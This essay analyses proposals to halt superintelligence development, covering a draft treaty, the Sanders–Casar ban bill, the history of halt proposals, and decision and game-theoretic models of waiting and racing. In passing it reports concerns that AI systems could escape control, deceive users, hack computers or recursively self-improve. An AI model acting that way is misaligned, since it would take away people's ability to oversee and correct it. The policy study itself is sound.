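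This part of the draft most resembles Joy's proposal. He too wanted people to stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge and to report colleagues who carried on. The draft relies on legal prohibitions, interviews with researchers and whistleblowers, because inspectors cannot count ideas as they count chips. The draft also faces the objection Hughes made in 2001, that no clear line separates safe AI research from dangerous research. It describes its restrictions as narrowly targeted at work that leads towards superintelligence or undermines verification, but an idea that makes a medical model cheaper to train could do the same for a dangerous one.

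AI systems that do research make this harder still. The agreement would let people keep running existing models, and those models can look for better algorithms. An inspector who confirmed that a data center was not training any models would still need to know what the models running there were working on. The proposal calls for verifying that chips serve only acceptable purposes, but that requires much closer scrutiny of what their owners are doing. It acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information.

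### How it would start and end

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all of this at once. They describe stages leading from present arrangements to the full agreement, and steps towards it that different parties could take now. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions, visa bans and restrictions on buying chips or chipmaking equipment. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt a project trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

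They thought their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that new methods could weaken it. More than a year later, on the assumption in the example above, a training run at their upper threshold can achieve what would have taken about three times as much compute then.

The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence without catastrophic risk, which the authors think could take decades. The October 2025 statement also required strong public support. They admit that waiting would deprive people of some useful AI systems, burden industry, give up the American lead and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They still prefer a halt to a race they believe could end in human extinction.

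### The bills in Washington and London

Sen. Bernie Sanders' office announced an American bill on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of other advanced AI.

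The pause in the bill (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House) would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. This limit is ten times the upper threshold in the draft agreement, so developers could still train models the size of DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B.

The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was operating and had issued safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This condition for ending the pause is much easier to meet than the one in the draft agreement, because a department can issue rules whether or not anyone has learned how to control a superintelligence. How much the pause achieved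 would depend on how strict the rules were.

In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, Sanders and Casar proposed up to 20 years in prison for people who broke the law, and compared this with the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what they called the "corporate death penalty". In practice, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, a company could lose its authorisation to operate, and the government could seize assets connected with a violation. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

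Alex Sobel, a member of the British Parliament, has a bill on superintelligence too. Neither his bill nor the American one is law.

The American bill is still in committee. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave it poor chances in a Republican-controlled Congress. The Democrats won both chambers in November, and Landes reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari then renewed the call for a pause, regulation and a permanent ban. But President Trump had told the United Nations in September that he would encourage superintelligence and not "rein it in", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Some people who worry about AI are also unconvinced. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for a more measured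 approach, in a statement quoted by Roll Call.

### What would be illegal?

The sponsors have defined superintelligence in two different ways. Their summary of the bill covers any system that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A system that matches people is usually called AGI, so a ban based on this definition would include AGI. If Brockman was right that GPT-6 Astra had reached AGI, the ban would include a model that already exists.

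The press release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses a stricter definition, which requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, whatever its other abilities.

Even the higher bar doesn't specify which domains count, or whether to compare the system with an average adult or with the best expert in each. The Future of Life Institute sets the bar higher again. Its superintelligence has to significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, told CBS that a group of AIs smarter than all eight billion people together "would certainly count", but that example doesn't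 help with borderline cases. These definitions are not much easier to test than the one the mathematician I. J. Good gave in the 1960s, when he described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could surpass any person at every intellectual activity.

Sanders and Casar do not rely on the definition alone. Their bill also prohibits systems with any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning traits that could lead to superintelligence. They include the capacity to:

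- automate AI research or greatly accelerate it
- get round restrictions and hack into computers
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

These capabilities are easier to test for, but many existing systems may have them. That is the main complaint in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The sponsors said in September that current models could hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI, so by their own account the leading companies' products would be illegal. The bill forbids people to develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company, and punishes reckless as well as deliberate violations. Reason objects to banning systems for what they could do, before they have done any harm.

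Some evidence supports the claim about research. In November the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Lawyers could argue about whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also covers systems that can automate research, and "greatly" does not qualify that part.

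The trait of deceiving humans could apply to even more systems. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that current models lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it, and even a fairly small model can lie. Read literally, the bill might make it illegal to keep such a model on a laptop. That reading would also make the 10^25 threshold largely redundant, because most advanced systems above it would be permanently illegal anyway.

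Casar answers that the bill would not pause all AI, and he told reporters he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. That shows what he intends, but courts would have to apply the words of the law. The sponsors give a better answer in their press release, where Casar says the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities such as AI that develops new AI, so covering some existing systems is part of its purpose. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might keep a model after changing it. This could work for hacking or weapons design, but it is harder to see how a company would remove the capacity to deceive from a model that can write a convincing villain.

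Reason's objection to punishing people before any harm occurs is weaker. Governments already forbid people to build nuclear weapons at home, even if no one is harmed. A law that applied only after an irreversible accident would be useless. The sponsors still need to explain why each of the six traits is dangerous enough to justify prison.

Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thinks some Republicans might support it. A narrower bill would avoid the argument about deception, but it would need to define recursive self-improvement clearly. According to Reason, the existing bill uses the term only once and never defines it.

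The draft agreement avoids much of this difficulty by limiting the number of operations used to train a model. Inspectors can check that nobody has used more than 10^24 operations without having to recognise a superintelligence. The rule is clear, but it also forbids large training runs that would have produced something harmless, a drawback that Scher and colleagues accept. Counting operations does not help with the restrictions on research, where somebody would still have to judge which work leads towards superintelligence.

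### What people are asking for now

The central demand, now as in 1990, is that nobody should build a machine that could take control away from people. The main reason has not changed either. De Garis feared that nobody could predict what a self-improving machine would do. In September, Sanders similarly argued that it was irresponsible to let companies make their products more advanced if their own leaders admitted they were losing control.

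The recent proposals are narrower than Joy's. They cover only the most capable AI systems and the research behind them, not genetics or nanotechnology, although a broad limit on training could still delay some medical models.

The people making the demand have also changed. De Garis and Joy wrote as individuals, and neither drafted a law. Today treaty drafters and members of Congress are making it, with support from some of the people who would lose their current jobs if it were met. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill in statements quoted by the Los Angeles Times. Scholz said the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe.

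The biggest change is in enforcement. A critic who uses Drexler's argument about inspectors against the draft agreement now has to explain how a developer would hide thousands of chips, or how soon better algorithms would make them unnecessary. Based on the table above, better algorithms could do that in a few years, unless the restrictions on research worked.

The proposals differ most on how a halt should end. De Garis asked in 1990 whether a successful ban should last forever, and Joy planned no end to relinquishment. The draft agreement would allow superintelligence once it was safe, and so would the October 2025 statement if the public also agreed. The American bill is closer to Joy. Its pause is temporary, but its ban on superintelligence would remain even if scientists learned how to build it safely, unless Congress passed another law to lift it.

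## Why do people keep arriving at the same proposal?

De Garis was building artificial brains when he considered a ban, Joy was designing computers, and Sanders has spent decades in politics, yet they arrived at much the same idea. Nobody seems to have studied why the idea keeps coming back. Struckman and Kupiec came closest, but they asked only why people had signed one letter.

Several explanations are plausible, and each predicts something different about who should propose a halt and when.

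| Explanation | Who should propose a halt? | When? |
|---|---|---|
| The argument for waiting is a good one | Anyone who thinks the harm would be irreversible and waiting would help | At any time |
| Newcomers reinvent it | People who don't know the earlier debate | Whenever new people hear about the risk |
| Advances in AI alarm people | People who have just seen AI improve | Soon after a striking release |
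| Nobody has made AI safe | Safety researchers who have lost hope | After years of slow progress |
| Earlier restraint offers a model | Scientists who know the precedents | Once there are precedents to cite |
| Apocalyptic stories shape people's fears | People raised on those stories | At any time, whatever the evidence |
| A halt is good for business | Companies that would gain from one | When it would hurt their rivals |

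The history is only a rough test of these predictions, because people who thought of a halt and quietly dropped the idea left few records.

### The value of waiting

The simplest explanation is that the argument for waiting is sound and easy to find. Suppose building a technology now has a 90% chance of benefiting society by 100 units and a 10% chance of harming it by 100. On average, building it now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80 units.

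Now suppose society can wait for one period, losing 5% of the value, and learn in the meantime whether the technology is good or bad. It then builds only if the technology is good. Waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 100 = 85.5, more than the 80 from building at once, even though the odds favoured building from the start. If society learns nothing while it waits, it builds anyway, and the result is worth 0.95 × 80 = 76.

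More generally, waiting to learn is better when *pL* > *d*(1 − *p*)*G*, where *p* is the chance of a bad outcome, *L* is the loss, *G* is the gain, and *d* is the fraction of the gain that delay would forfeit. The left side is the expected loss that waiting avoids, and the right side is the expected gain that it gives up. In the example, 10 is greater than 4.5, and waiting would remain better until delay forfeited about 11% of the gain.

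People who disagree about the odds can therefore still agree on waiting. James Koppel, who signed the 2023 letter, thought that a 1% chance of extinction was reason enough not to build. If a delay gives up 5% of the gain and reveals whether building would cause extinction, a 1% chance justifies waiting as long as the loss is more than about five times as large as the gain. Most people would consider human extinction at least that bad.

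The argument fails if the loss is easy to reverse. If society could undo a bad outcome with a loss of 5, building now would be worth 89.5, and nobody should wait. It also fails if people would learn too little by waiting. With a chance *q* of learning the truth, waiting is worth 76 + 9.5*q*, so it is the better choice only if *q* is above roughly 42%. A person can therefore take the danger seriously and still oppose a particular pause. Amodei objected to the 2023 proposals because he thought people would have learned too little from a pause at that time.

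### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models the problem more generally. At each date, a company decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. It learns partly by scaling up, because a larger system reveals more about its effects, and partly by waiting, because some side effects take time to appear. Scaling up risks committing society to something dangerous, while waiting delays the benefits.

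The company gains when society gains, but it cares relatively more about big successes and less about disasters, for instance because other people bear part of the harm. It may therefore want to go faster than society would. The regulator knows no more than the company, and probably less. Given what it knows, the regulator works out how fast it would scale the technology itself and sets that speed as the upper limit. The limit changes as evidence comes in, and the company can always go more slowly.

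Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy in their model gives society a better guarantee in the worst case, whatever the company has learned and however much it likes risk. The intuition is that if a company that is keener than society to push ahead chooses to stay below the limit, it has probably learned something that makes caution worthwhile for everyone. They also prove that, with a finite number of technology levels, this is the only such policy that a regulator would never have a reason to replace partway through.

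In this model, a conditional halt is a limit that stays at the current level until the evidence improves. The theorems do not show whether the limit should be that low now. That depends heavily on whether society learns more by building or by waiting. As a small extension of the earlier example, suppose society builds a tenth of the technology now, learns from it whether the technology is good, and builds the rest one period later if it is.

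| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Build everything now | 80 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 85.5 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 76 |
| Build a tenth now and learn the truth from it | 84.95 |
| The same, if a tenth can do all the damage | 75.95 |

The small step is almost as good as waiting and learning, and far better than waiting and learning nothing. But if the small step could already cause the whole loss, it is slightly worse than waiting and learning nothing. Whether it could is one of the main disagreements between people who want pacing and people who want a halt. Supporters of pacing expect to learn most from systems slightly more capable than today's, and think such systems are mostly safe to build. Supporters of a halt fear that one of those systems could be capable enough to escape control.

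Waiting can also help if people use the time to reduce the danger, even if they learn nothing new about it. Koh and Sanguanmoo model this by letting a bad technology turn into a good one at some rate, for example through AI safety research or new laws. They assume a technology is harder to fix once it is used on a large scale. In the example, a delay that cut the chance of disaster from 10% to 4% would be worth 0.95 × 92 = 87.4, more than a delay that only revealed the truth about the danger.

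The two economists don't think their model shows that the earlier proposals were right. In hindsight, they call the 2023 letter premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from scaling them up. The first reason is weaker than the second, because a lack of harm doesn't show that building was the right choice. In the example, society would avoid harm nine times out of ten if it built at once, even though waiting was the better choice every time.

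### When waiting costs too much

Nick Bostrom makes the best case that the loss from delay is much greater than 5%. Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. Superintelligence might save people alive now, who will otherwise die of ageing and disease. He mainly considers the effects on these people, and leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent. On that basis, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

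If a delay in the example reduced the value of the outcome by 15%, waiting and learning would be worth only 76.5, and building at once would be better. But extinction looks much worse if the loss of all later generations also counts, as many supporters of a halt believe.

Although Bostrom set out to examine what would be lost by waiting, he still finds a use for a pause. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

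The history fits this explanation fairly well. People with very different careers and politics have arrived at the proposal, and those who rejected it usually disputed one of its premises. Dertouzos saw no good evidence of danger. In 2002, Bostrom thought superintelligence could protect people from other threats, so he saw delay as a drawback. Vinge accepted the danger but did not believe anyone could arrange the wait, whereas the example assumes that society can make a choice and stick to it.

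The value of waiting cannot explain when these proposals appear, because the argument for waiting was as valid in 2005, when hardly anyone was making it, as in 2023.

### A newcomer on LessWrong

Many people also seem to arrive at the proposal without knowing anyone has made it before. On 18 November 2020, Otto Barten, an engineer from the Netherlands, posted *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Barten (2020) argued that nobody knew whether researchers could make AGI safe in time, so people should also try to delay it until it was safe. He thought states would have to impose the delay, since companies and academics had no incentive to hold back. He also hoped the threat of a delay would make them spend more on safety.

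Barten had already discussed the idea with Daniel Kokotajlo, who disagreed, and he listed the objections in his post. Three came from Kokotajlo:

- The campaign would alienate AI researchers from the people working on safety.
- Governments are hard to influence, and even harder to influence in the right direction.
- Computers would continue to improve during the delay, so AGI might advance faster and more dangerously once somebody did build it.

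Barten had collected two more objections to a delay from other conversations. One was that people worried about AI could achieve more by working on safety directly, and the other was that a delay might bind only the most careful developers.

He had an answer to most of these. A separate group could run the campaign, so that safety researchers would not take the blame. Most people can't do safety research anyway, but they could argue for a delay. A global treaty would bind careless developers too. He admitted that the point about faster computers needed more thought. Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, which now argues that the US government could make American companies slow down.

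The replies were mostly discouraging. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, expected regulation to fail because everybody likes scientific progress. He also expected AI researchers to see supporters of regulation as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". He thought the first step was to persuade AI researchers to care about the danger, and wondered whether anyone would still need a treaty after that. Two years later, Grace quoted his comment as an example of the attitude she was arguing against.

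Another commenter said they had been in or near this debate since the 1990s. Barten asked who else had held his view, and added, "I would honestly love to know, because frankly it feels lonely." He said everyone he had met either had no fear of AI or believed in a technical solution and opposed regulation.

The veteran replied that some kind of regulation or organised restriction had seemed to be the first thing many people suggested when they learned about the risks, especially people who weren't enthusiastic about the technology. Around the Foresight Institute, these people were often newcomers or a sort of loyal opposition. Elsewhere, newspaper articles calling for a simple precautionary approach appeared constantly. The veteran couldn't remember many names after so long, so this is weak evidence of how common the view was, but it is consistent with what Finney and Drexler wrote at the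 time.

The same person warned Barten that the "Should we do X" question in his title was "a pretty reliable danger flag", because it treats the whole world, or an imagined group of good people, as if it had a single will. Governments contain factions that disagree, and they don't trust one another. Yudkowsky had made a similar complaint about Joy's "we" in 2001.

It is fair to criticize a plan that doesn't name anybody to carry it out. Grace also dislikes loose talk about what "we" should do, but concluded that people who ask only what safety researchers or Americans can do may overlook others who are better placed to act. Because there is no single "we", a halt needs negotiation, which could still succeed.

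The veteran's comment tentatively credited the word "relinquishment" to Bill McKibben, but Bill Joy was using it in April 2000, three years before McKibben published *Enough*. The veteran probably confused the two men.

McKibben was the first person Barten had found who took AGI seriously as a danger and did not trust a technical solution. Barten then read *Falter*, a more recent book by McKibben, but it cited no one else who shared that view, and he still felt alone. He apparently didn't know that Sotala and Yampolskiy had reviewed several proposals for bans and moratoria in 2013.

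### Other people who thought it was new

In the Extropy Institute reply of 2000, More accused Joy of a "public show of ignorance" about earlier work, although Joy was less of a newcomer than that implied. Sharpe is a clearer example of someone unfamiliar with earlier work. *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* proposed pausing work on frontier AGI and investing in narrower tools and defences. During a final review of the essay, Sharpe found many older posts that made many of the same points. Even Amodei, who has worked in AI for years, dated the idea of a pause to 2023.

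Some newcomers also change their minds, which would help keep the idea looking new. H.F., who wrote a post about a future without AGI, added a note to it in January 2024. After discussing the post with others, H.F. no longer thought it realistic to stop technological progress permanently, and doubted that even a long pause was feasible. One case cannot show how common this is, but if it is common, most experienced people will be sceptics and new supporters will find few allies among them.

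Otto Barten directs the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that informs the public about existential risks, according to his TIME profile, *Otto Barten*. In articles listed there, he called an AI pause humanity's best hope of avoiding extinction in 2023 and proposed a conditional treaty in 2024.

Reinvention explains why so many of these essays sound alike and receive the same answers, but not why newcomers choose this idea over others, unless the argument for waiting is easy to find. It also doesn't explain why MIRI's staff, who knew the debate best, drafted their treaty after they had heard every objection and raised several themselves.

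### After each advance

If visible progress in AI causes the proposals, they should cluster soon after impressive new systems appear, and since 2020 they often have. The Future of Life Institute published its letter eight days after GPT-4 came out. A few weeks earlier, *AGI in sight* had called for slowing the race, blamed OpenAI for helping to start it with GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and complained that no regulation had slowed AGI development at all. Microsoft released its Bing chatbot while the post was being prepared, and the post includes a note speculating that the chatbot might be GPT-4. Amodei also cited a recent acceleration when he called for pacing in September 2026.

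People who think AGI is centuries away have no reason to stop it now. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barten wrote that learning what AGI is, and that it may arrive soon, is often the first step towards worrying about it. He added that this knowledge might also increase the risk in other ways, presumably because some people would want AGI for themselves.

Before 2020, proposals to halt AI matched advances in the technology much less closely. De Garis considered a ban during a lean period for AI, when investors were losing interest. A conversation in a bar and forecasts about molecular electronics alarmed Joy. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the best Go players in 2016, but neither victory started a comparable campaign to stop AI. Perhaps people could tell that a machine for playing board games would not soon do anything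 else, whereas ChatGPT could attempt almost any task involving text.

Barten's case is mixed. OpenAI released GPT-3 a few months before he posted his essay, but by December 2019 he was already looking for people outside AI to work on the risks of AGI.

People may be reacting more to how fast machines change than to what machines can do. Koh and Sanguanmoo quote Butler, who wrote in 1872 that he feared none of the existing machines, only "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different". They also quote Pope Leo XIV, who in a 2026 encyclical asked for politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". His request responds to a similar feeling, though it is not a proposal to halt AGI.

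A new system therefore seems to affect how many people listen to the proposal more than whether anyone makes it. It also attracts reporters, whose coverage leaves a better record. This may explain some of the clustering, since an essay like Barten's could easily have been published in a quiet year and forgotten.

### When safety research disappoints

People who want to avoid a catastrophe without stopping AI have to make it safe in time. If the safety work keeps looking unfinished, some of them will probably eventually call for a halt, and those who do are likely to know the technical problem well.

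Yudkowsky is the clearest example. He dismissed Joy's proposal in 2001 but called for a worldwide shutdown in 2023, because he had lost hope in the technical work and not because he had become much more optimistic about politics.

In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, the software engineer Wei Dai argues that early safety researchers clearly made a mistake by not emphasising that alignment might be impossible in the time available without a long pause. Dai also criticises their original plan to race to build a friendly AI before somebody built an unfriendly one, and reports having argued against it from the beginning.

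According to Dai, the mistake could easily happen again, because keeping control of AI is only one of the problems. People may need to understand consciousness before they can know how to treat AI systems well. Learning to resist manipulation by AI may require progress in philosophy that takes decades, and power may become concentrated in ways that nobody knows how to prevent. Dai worries that a new research community will form around each of these problems, and that members with careers and reputations invested in their solutions will find it harder to admit that they need more time.

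This would help explain why insiders are the ones who revive the idea of a halt, and why they do so late. A person who has spent ten years on a technical solution has strong reasons to avoid concluding that it won't be ready.

Disappointment alone does not lead people to propose a halt. They also need to think a halt is possible, or at least worth demanding. One person who replied to Dai had believed since the early 1990s that a pause long enough to be useful was infeasible, and had since changed only in becoming more pessimistic about technical solutions too. This person expected the world to "end up just going for it" and to survive, if at all, by luck.

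Another reply raised a problem for anyone who wants to set a condition for ending a pause. People have been trying for centuries to get those who act on their behalf to serve them faithfully, so a few decades might not be enough to solve the same problem for AI.

Conversely, Amodei believes people can build AI safely and rejects a halt. However, many people with no experience of safety research have proposed one. Joy and de Garis distrusted technical safeguards before there was a safety research field that could have disappointed them. Barten's distrust in 2020 came from his work as an engineer. Engineers build something, it blows up, and they try again, and he thought that approach was sure to go wrong with AGI.

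### Copying earlier scientists

Scientists had limited their own work before, most famously when biologists paused some experiments on recombinant DNA in the 1970s. If these precedents inspired the proposals, scientists should be prominent among the supporters, and the proposals should resemble those earlier limits.

Several of the proposals drew on earlier efforts to control dangerous technologies. Bill Joy cited the history of nuclear and biological weapons, and the 2023 letter pointed out that society had paused other dangerous technologies. OpenAI's proposed agency was modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. A commenter under *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?* suggested treating AI research like an illegal biological weapons programme, but added that this might not work because AI seemed different in two ways. Biologists barred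 from making weapons still have plenty of other research to do, and biological weapons have never been crucial to any country's arsenal.

But Joy's main example, the atomic bomb, was a failure. He wrote that "We didn't do well then", in a passage quoted by IATP. De Garis also mentioned nuclear physicists because they had not stopped to think. Butler had no scientific moratorium to copy in 1863, and still wanted to destroy every machine. It seems more likely that people first decide that something must stop, and then take the form of their proposal, such as a moratorium or an inspectorate, from precedents. Precedents probably also make the proposal sound less eccentric.

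### Is it a religious story?

Sceptics have suggested that fears about superintelligence come from religion more than from evidence. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has done the most careful work on this, although he mainly wrote about people who looked forward to intelligent machines. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) compared popular books on robotics and AI with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world and found three shared elements: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of humans so that they can live there in purified bodies.

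His main examples were Moravec and Kurzweil. Geraci and Robinson compare the structure of the two men's claims with texts such as the Book of Revelation and 4 Ezra, a Jewish apocalypse. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) makes the stronger claim that these beliefs result from the pervasive influence of the Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic tradition.

This extends easily to people who want a halt, who also describe a decisive moment coming soon and a few people who understand what others do not. De Garis is the best example, since Geraci discusses his work and he also considered a ban. The war he described between Cosmists and Terrans, with billions of deaths, closely resembles a final battle between good and evil, although de Garis had trouble deciding which side was good.

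But in the religious stories, the end is part of God's plan and nobody can prevent it, whereas people who propose a halt think humans can still choose. Vinge's claim that the Singularity would come even if every government feared it is much closer to prophecy. If apocalyptic stories have influenced this debate, they may have done more to make AGI seem inevitable than to make people want to stop it.

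Geraci also argues in *Engineering Prophecies* that the resemblance is a reason for doubt, because no apocalyptic vision has come true so far. He notes the counterargument that Kurzweil and Moravec point to real technical achievements. His argument from past failures is fair against promises of immortality but weaker against warnings of extinction, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. The origin of a belief also does not settle whether it is true.

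The cultural explanation predicts that people brought up with these traditions will propose a halt more often than others who know as much about AI. Someone could test this by comparing countries, but nobody appears to have. The explanation also predicts that the proposals will not depend much on technical evidence, but the response to GPT-4 counts against that.

### Is it good for business?

The commercial explanation is that warnings about AI help the companies that give them. This is a version of regulatory capture, in which companies influence the rules and use them to keep out competitors. David Sacks accused Anthropic of this.

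A halt could protect whoever is ahead. Under MIRI's draft agreement, for example, the owners of the best existing models would face no new competition until the halt ended. A pause might also help a company that is behind. Musk signed the 2023 letter and launched a competitor to OpenAI about four months later, and catching up would have been easier if OpenAI had stopped.

But if this were the main explanation, the leading companies should be asking for a halt. They mostly ask for agencies, testing and pacing, which would let them continue. Sanders and Casar, who do want a ban, wrote a bill that could make the leading companies' current products illegal. Its pause also exempts any developer too small to train a model with more than 10^25 operations, so small companies could keep working below that limit, although they couldn't catch up with the leaders.

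The charge of self-interest is even less convincing for the early proposals. De Garis asked whether people should forbid his own line of work, and Joy was chief scientist of a company that sold computers. Campaigners and authors can gain donations, readers and attention from a frightening message, but so can advocates of nearly every other cause, including those who oppose a halt.

A company may want to develop its own AI quickly and also want rules that slow everyone else. The charge of commercial self-interest can therefore hold even if, as Koh and Sanguanmoo assume in their model, a firm may want to go faster than is good for society. This makes commercial interest a good reason to examine the details of what companies propose, especially who would have to stop and who would decide. But it explains little about why people outside the companies had been proposing a halt for decades before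 the companies did.

### Which explanations does the evidence favour?

No study has compared these explanations, so any ranking is an inference from the surviving words of a few dozen people. The evidence seems to favour a combination. The value of waiting best explains why the proposal is roughly the same each time, and why people could arrive at it without having read each other. Advances in AI best explain when large numbers of people pay attention, at least since 2022. Disappointment with safety research explains why the most surprising supporters, who once thought a halt was hopeless, came to support one.

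Much of the repetition in essays and forum posts probably comes from people reinventing the idea, but little of the recent work in legislatures and treaty drafts does. The cultural and commercial explanations apply to some individuals and some of the wording, but neither accounts for the whole range of people involved, from a nineteenth-century novelist to employees of the companies that would have to stop.

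Future events could test this ranking. If AI stopped improving for several years, public interest would probably fall, but a few people would keep proposing a halt because their argument does not depend on the latest model. If researchers found a convincing way to control superintelligence, most of the safety researchers who now want a halt would probably drop the idea. People who share McKibben's objection would not, since he was at least as worried that the technology would work as that it would go wrong.

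## Does competition between states and companies make a halt impossible?

Vinge and de Garis both doubted that anyone could get rivals to wait together, even if everyone would gain by waiting. The race objection is that each party gains by continuing, whatever the others do. A halt would then be unstable, because every member would have a reason to break it, even if they all preferred it to the race.

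### Two states and a shared risk

Suppose two equally advanced states can each race to build superintelligence or halt. If one races alone and succeeds, it gets 100 and the state that halted gets 20. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so they get 60 each on average. If both halt, they get 50 each. But any race, even by one state, has a probability *p* of ending in a catastrophe worth 0 to both. Each state can then expect:

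| | The other state halts | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 50 | 20(1 − *p*) |
| Race | 100(1 − *p*) | 60(1 − *p*) |

If the other state races, racing is always the better reply, because a state that stops alone still faces the risk of catastrophe and gives up its chance of winning. If the other state halts, racing is better only if 100(1 − *p*) is more than 50, which means *p* is below 1/2. Both states prefer a mutual race to a mutual halt only if 60(1 − *p*) is more than 50, which means *p* is below 1/6.

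| Chance of catastrophe | Both halt | Both race | Race alone | Halt alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 54 | 90 | 18 |
| 30% | 50 | 42 | 70 | 14 |
| 60% | 50 | 24 | 40 | 8 |

At 10%, both states would rather race, so rivalry isn't what prevents a halt. At 30%, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet each ends up with 42 when it could have had 50 if both had halted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and in this case the race objection is correct.

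If the risk is 60%, a state that expects the other to halt does worse by racing than by halting. Halting together is now stable, but so is racing together, because neither state wants to halt alone. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma. A state should halt if it thinks there is more than about a 62% chance that the other will too. If the risk is 80%, that threshold falls to 21%.

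Anyone who says that competition rules out a halt is therefore assuming something about how large the danger is. Two people can fully agree about the rivalry between the United States and China and still disagree about a halt, because they differ on *p* or on how far the two governments could trust each other.

### How bad the catastrophe is

The example favors racing because it makes the catastrophe only 20 points worse than losing safely, which is a small penalty for human extinction. If the catastrophe were worth −900, a state whose rival halted would do best to halt too whenever *p* was above 5%, and both states would prefer a mutual halt once *p* was above about 1%.

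A LessWrong post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, makes the same point with a simpler game in which nothing happens if nobody builds. If doom is as bad as winning is good, a mutual halt is stable only when the chance of doom is above 50%. That threshold falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. A commenter pointed out that leaders may not weigh things this way. A president who hopes to live until superintelligence cures ageing might accept a risk that the country as a whole should refuse.

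A greater expected advantage from winning the race may also make the race more dangerous. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) starts from the usual reason for racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, a rival that sees itself losing has a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. It could also steal the model. Good security would prevent the theft but leave the rival with fewer alternatives to an attack.

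To give a decisive advantage, a system would also have to pull far ahead of every army and every other AI, probably quickly, which would leave its makers little time to learn how to control it. Even if they learned to control it, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's institutions, which would defeat the purpose of joining the race to defend democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is an assurance game. Their illustration gives each state a payoff of 10 for mutual restraint and 1 for a mutual race, and in choosing these numbers they largely assume their conclusion. Their better argument is that people who justify a race by the enormous power of superintelligence can't easily treat it as an ordinary technology when they estimate the danger. But superintelligence might arrive slowly and give its owner only a moderate advantage, in which case both the danger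 and the reason to hurry would be smaller.

### A model of a moratorium

In May 2026, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues worked out when a moratorium would serve a state's own interests (*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). Aguirre, a co-author, had proposed his own limits on AI the year before. In their model, there are two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses moves more slowly but has no risk of causing one.

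The result depends on four quantities. One is the gap between the states. Another is the winner's advantage, *W*, which is 1 if the loser gets nothing and 0 if the loser does as well as the winner. The cost of catastrophe, *C*, uses the value of a safe win as its unit. Finally, σ stands for uncertainty about the technology, and a higher σ makes the race less predictable. If the other state pauses, pausing is the best reply when

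*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × *L* − 1

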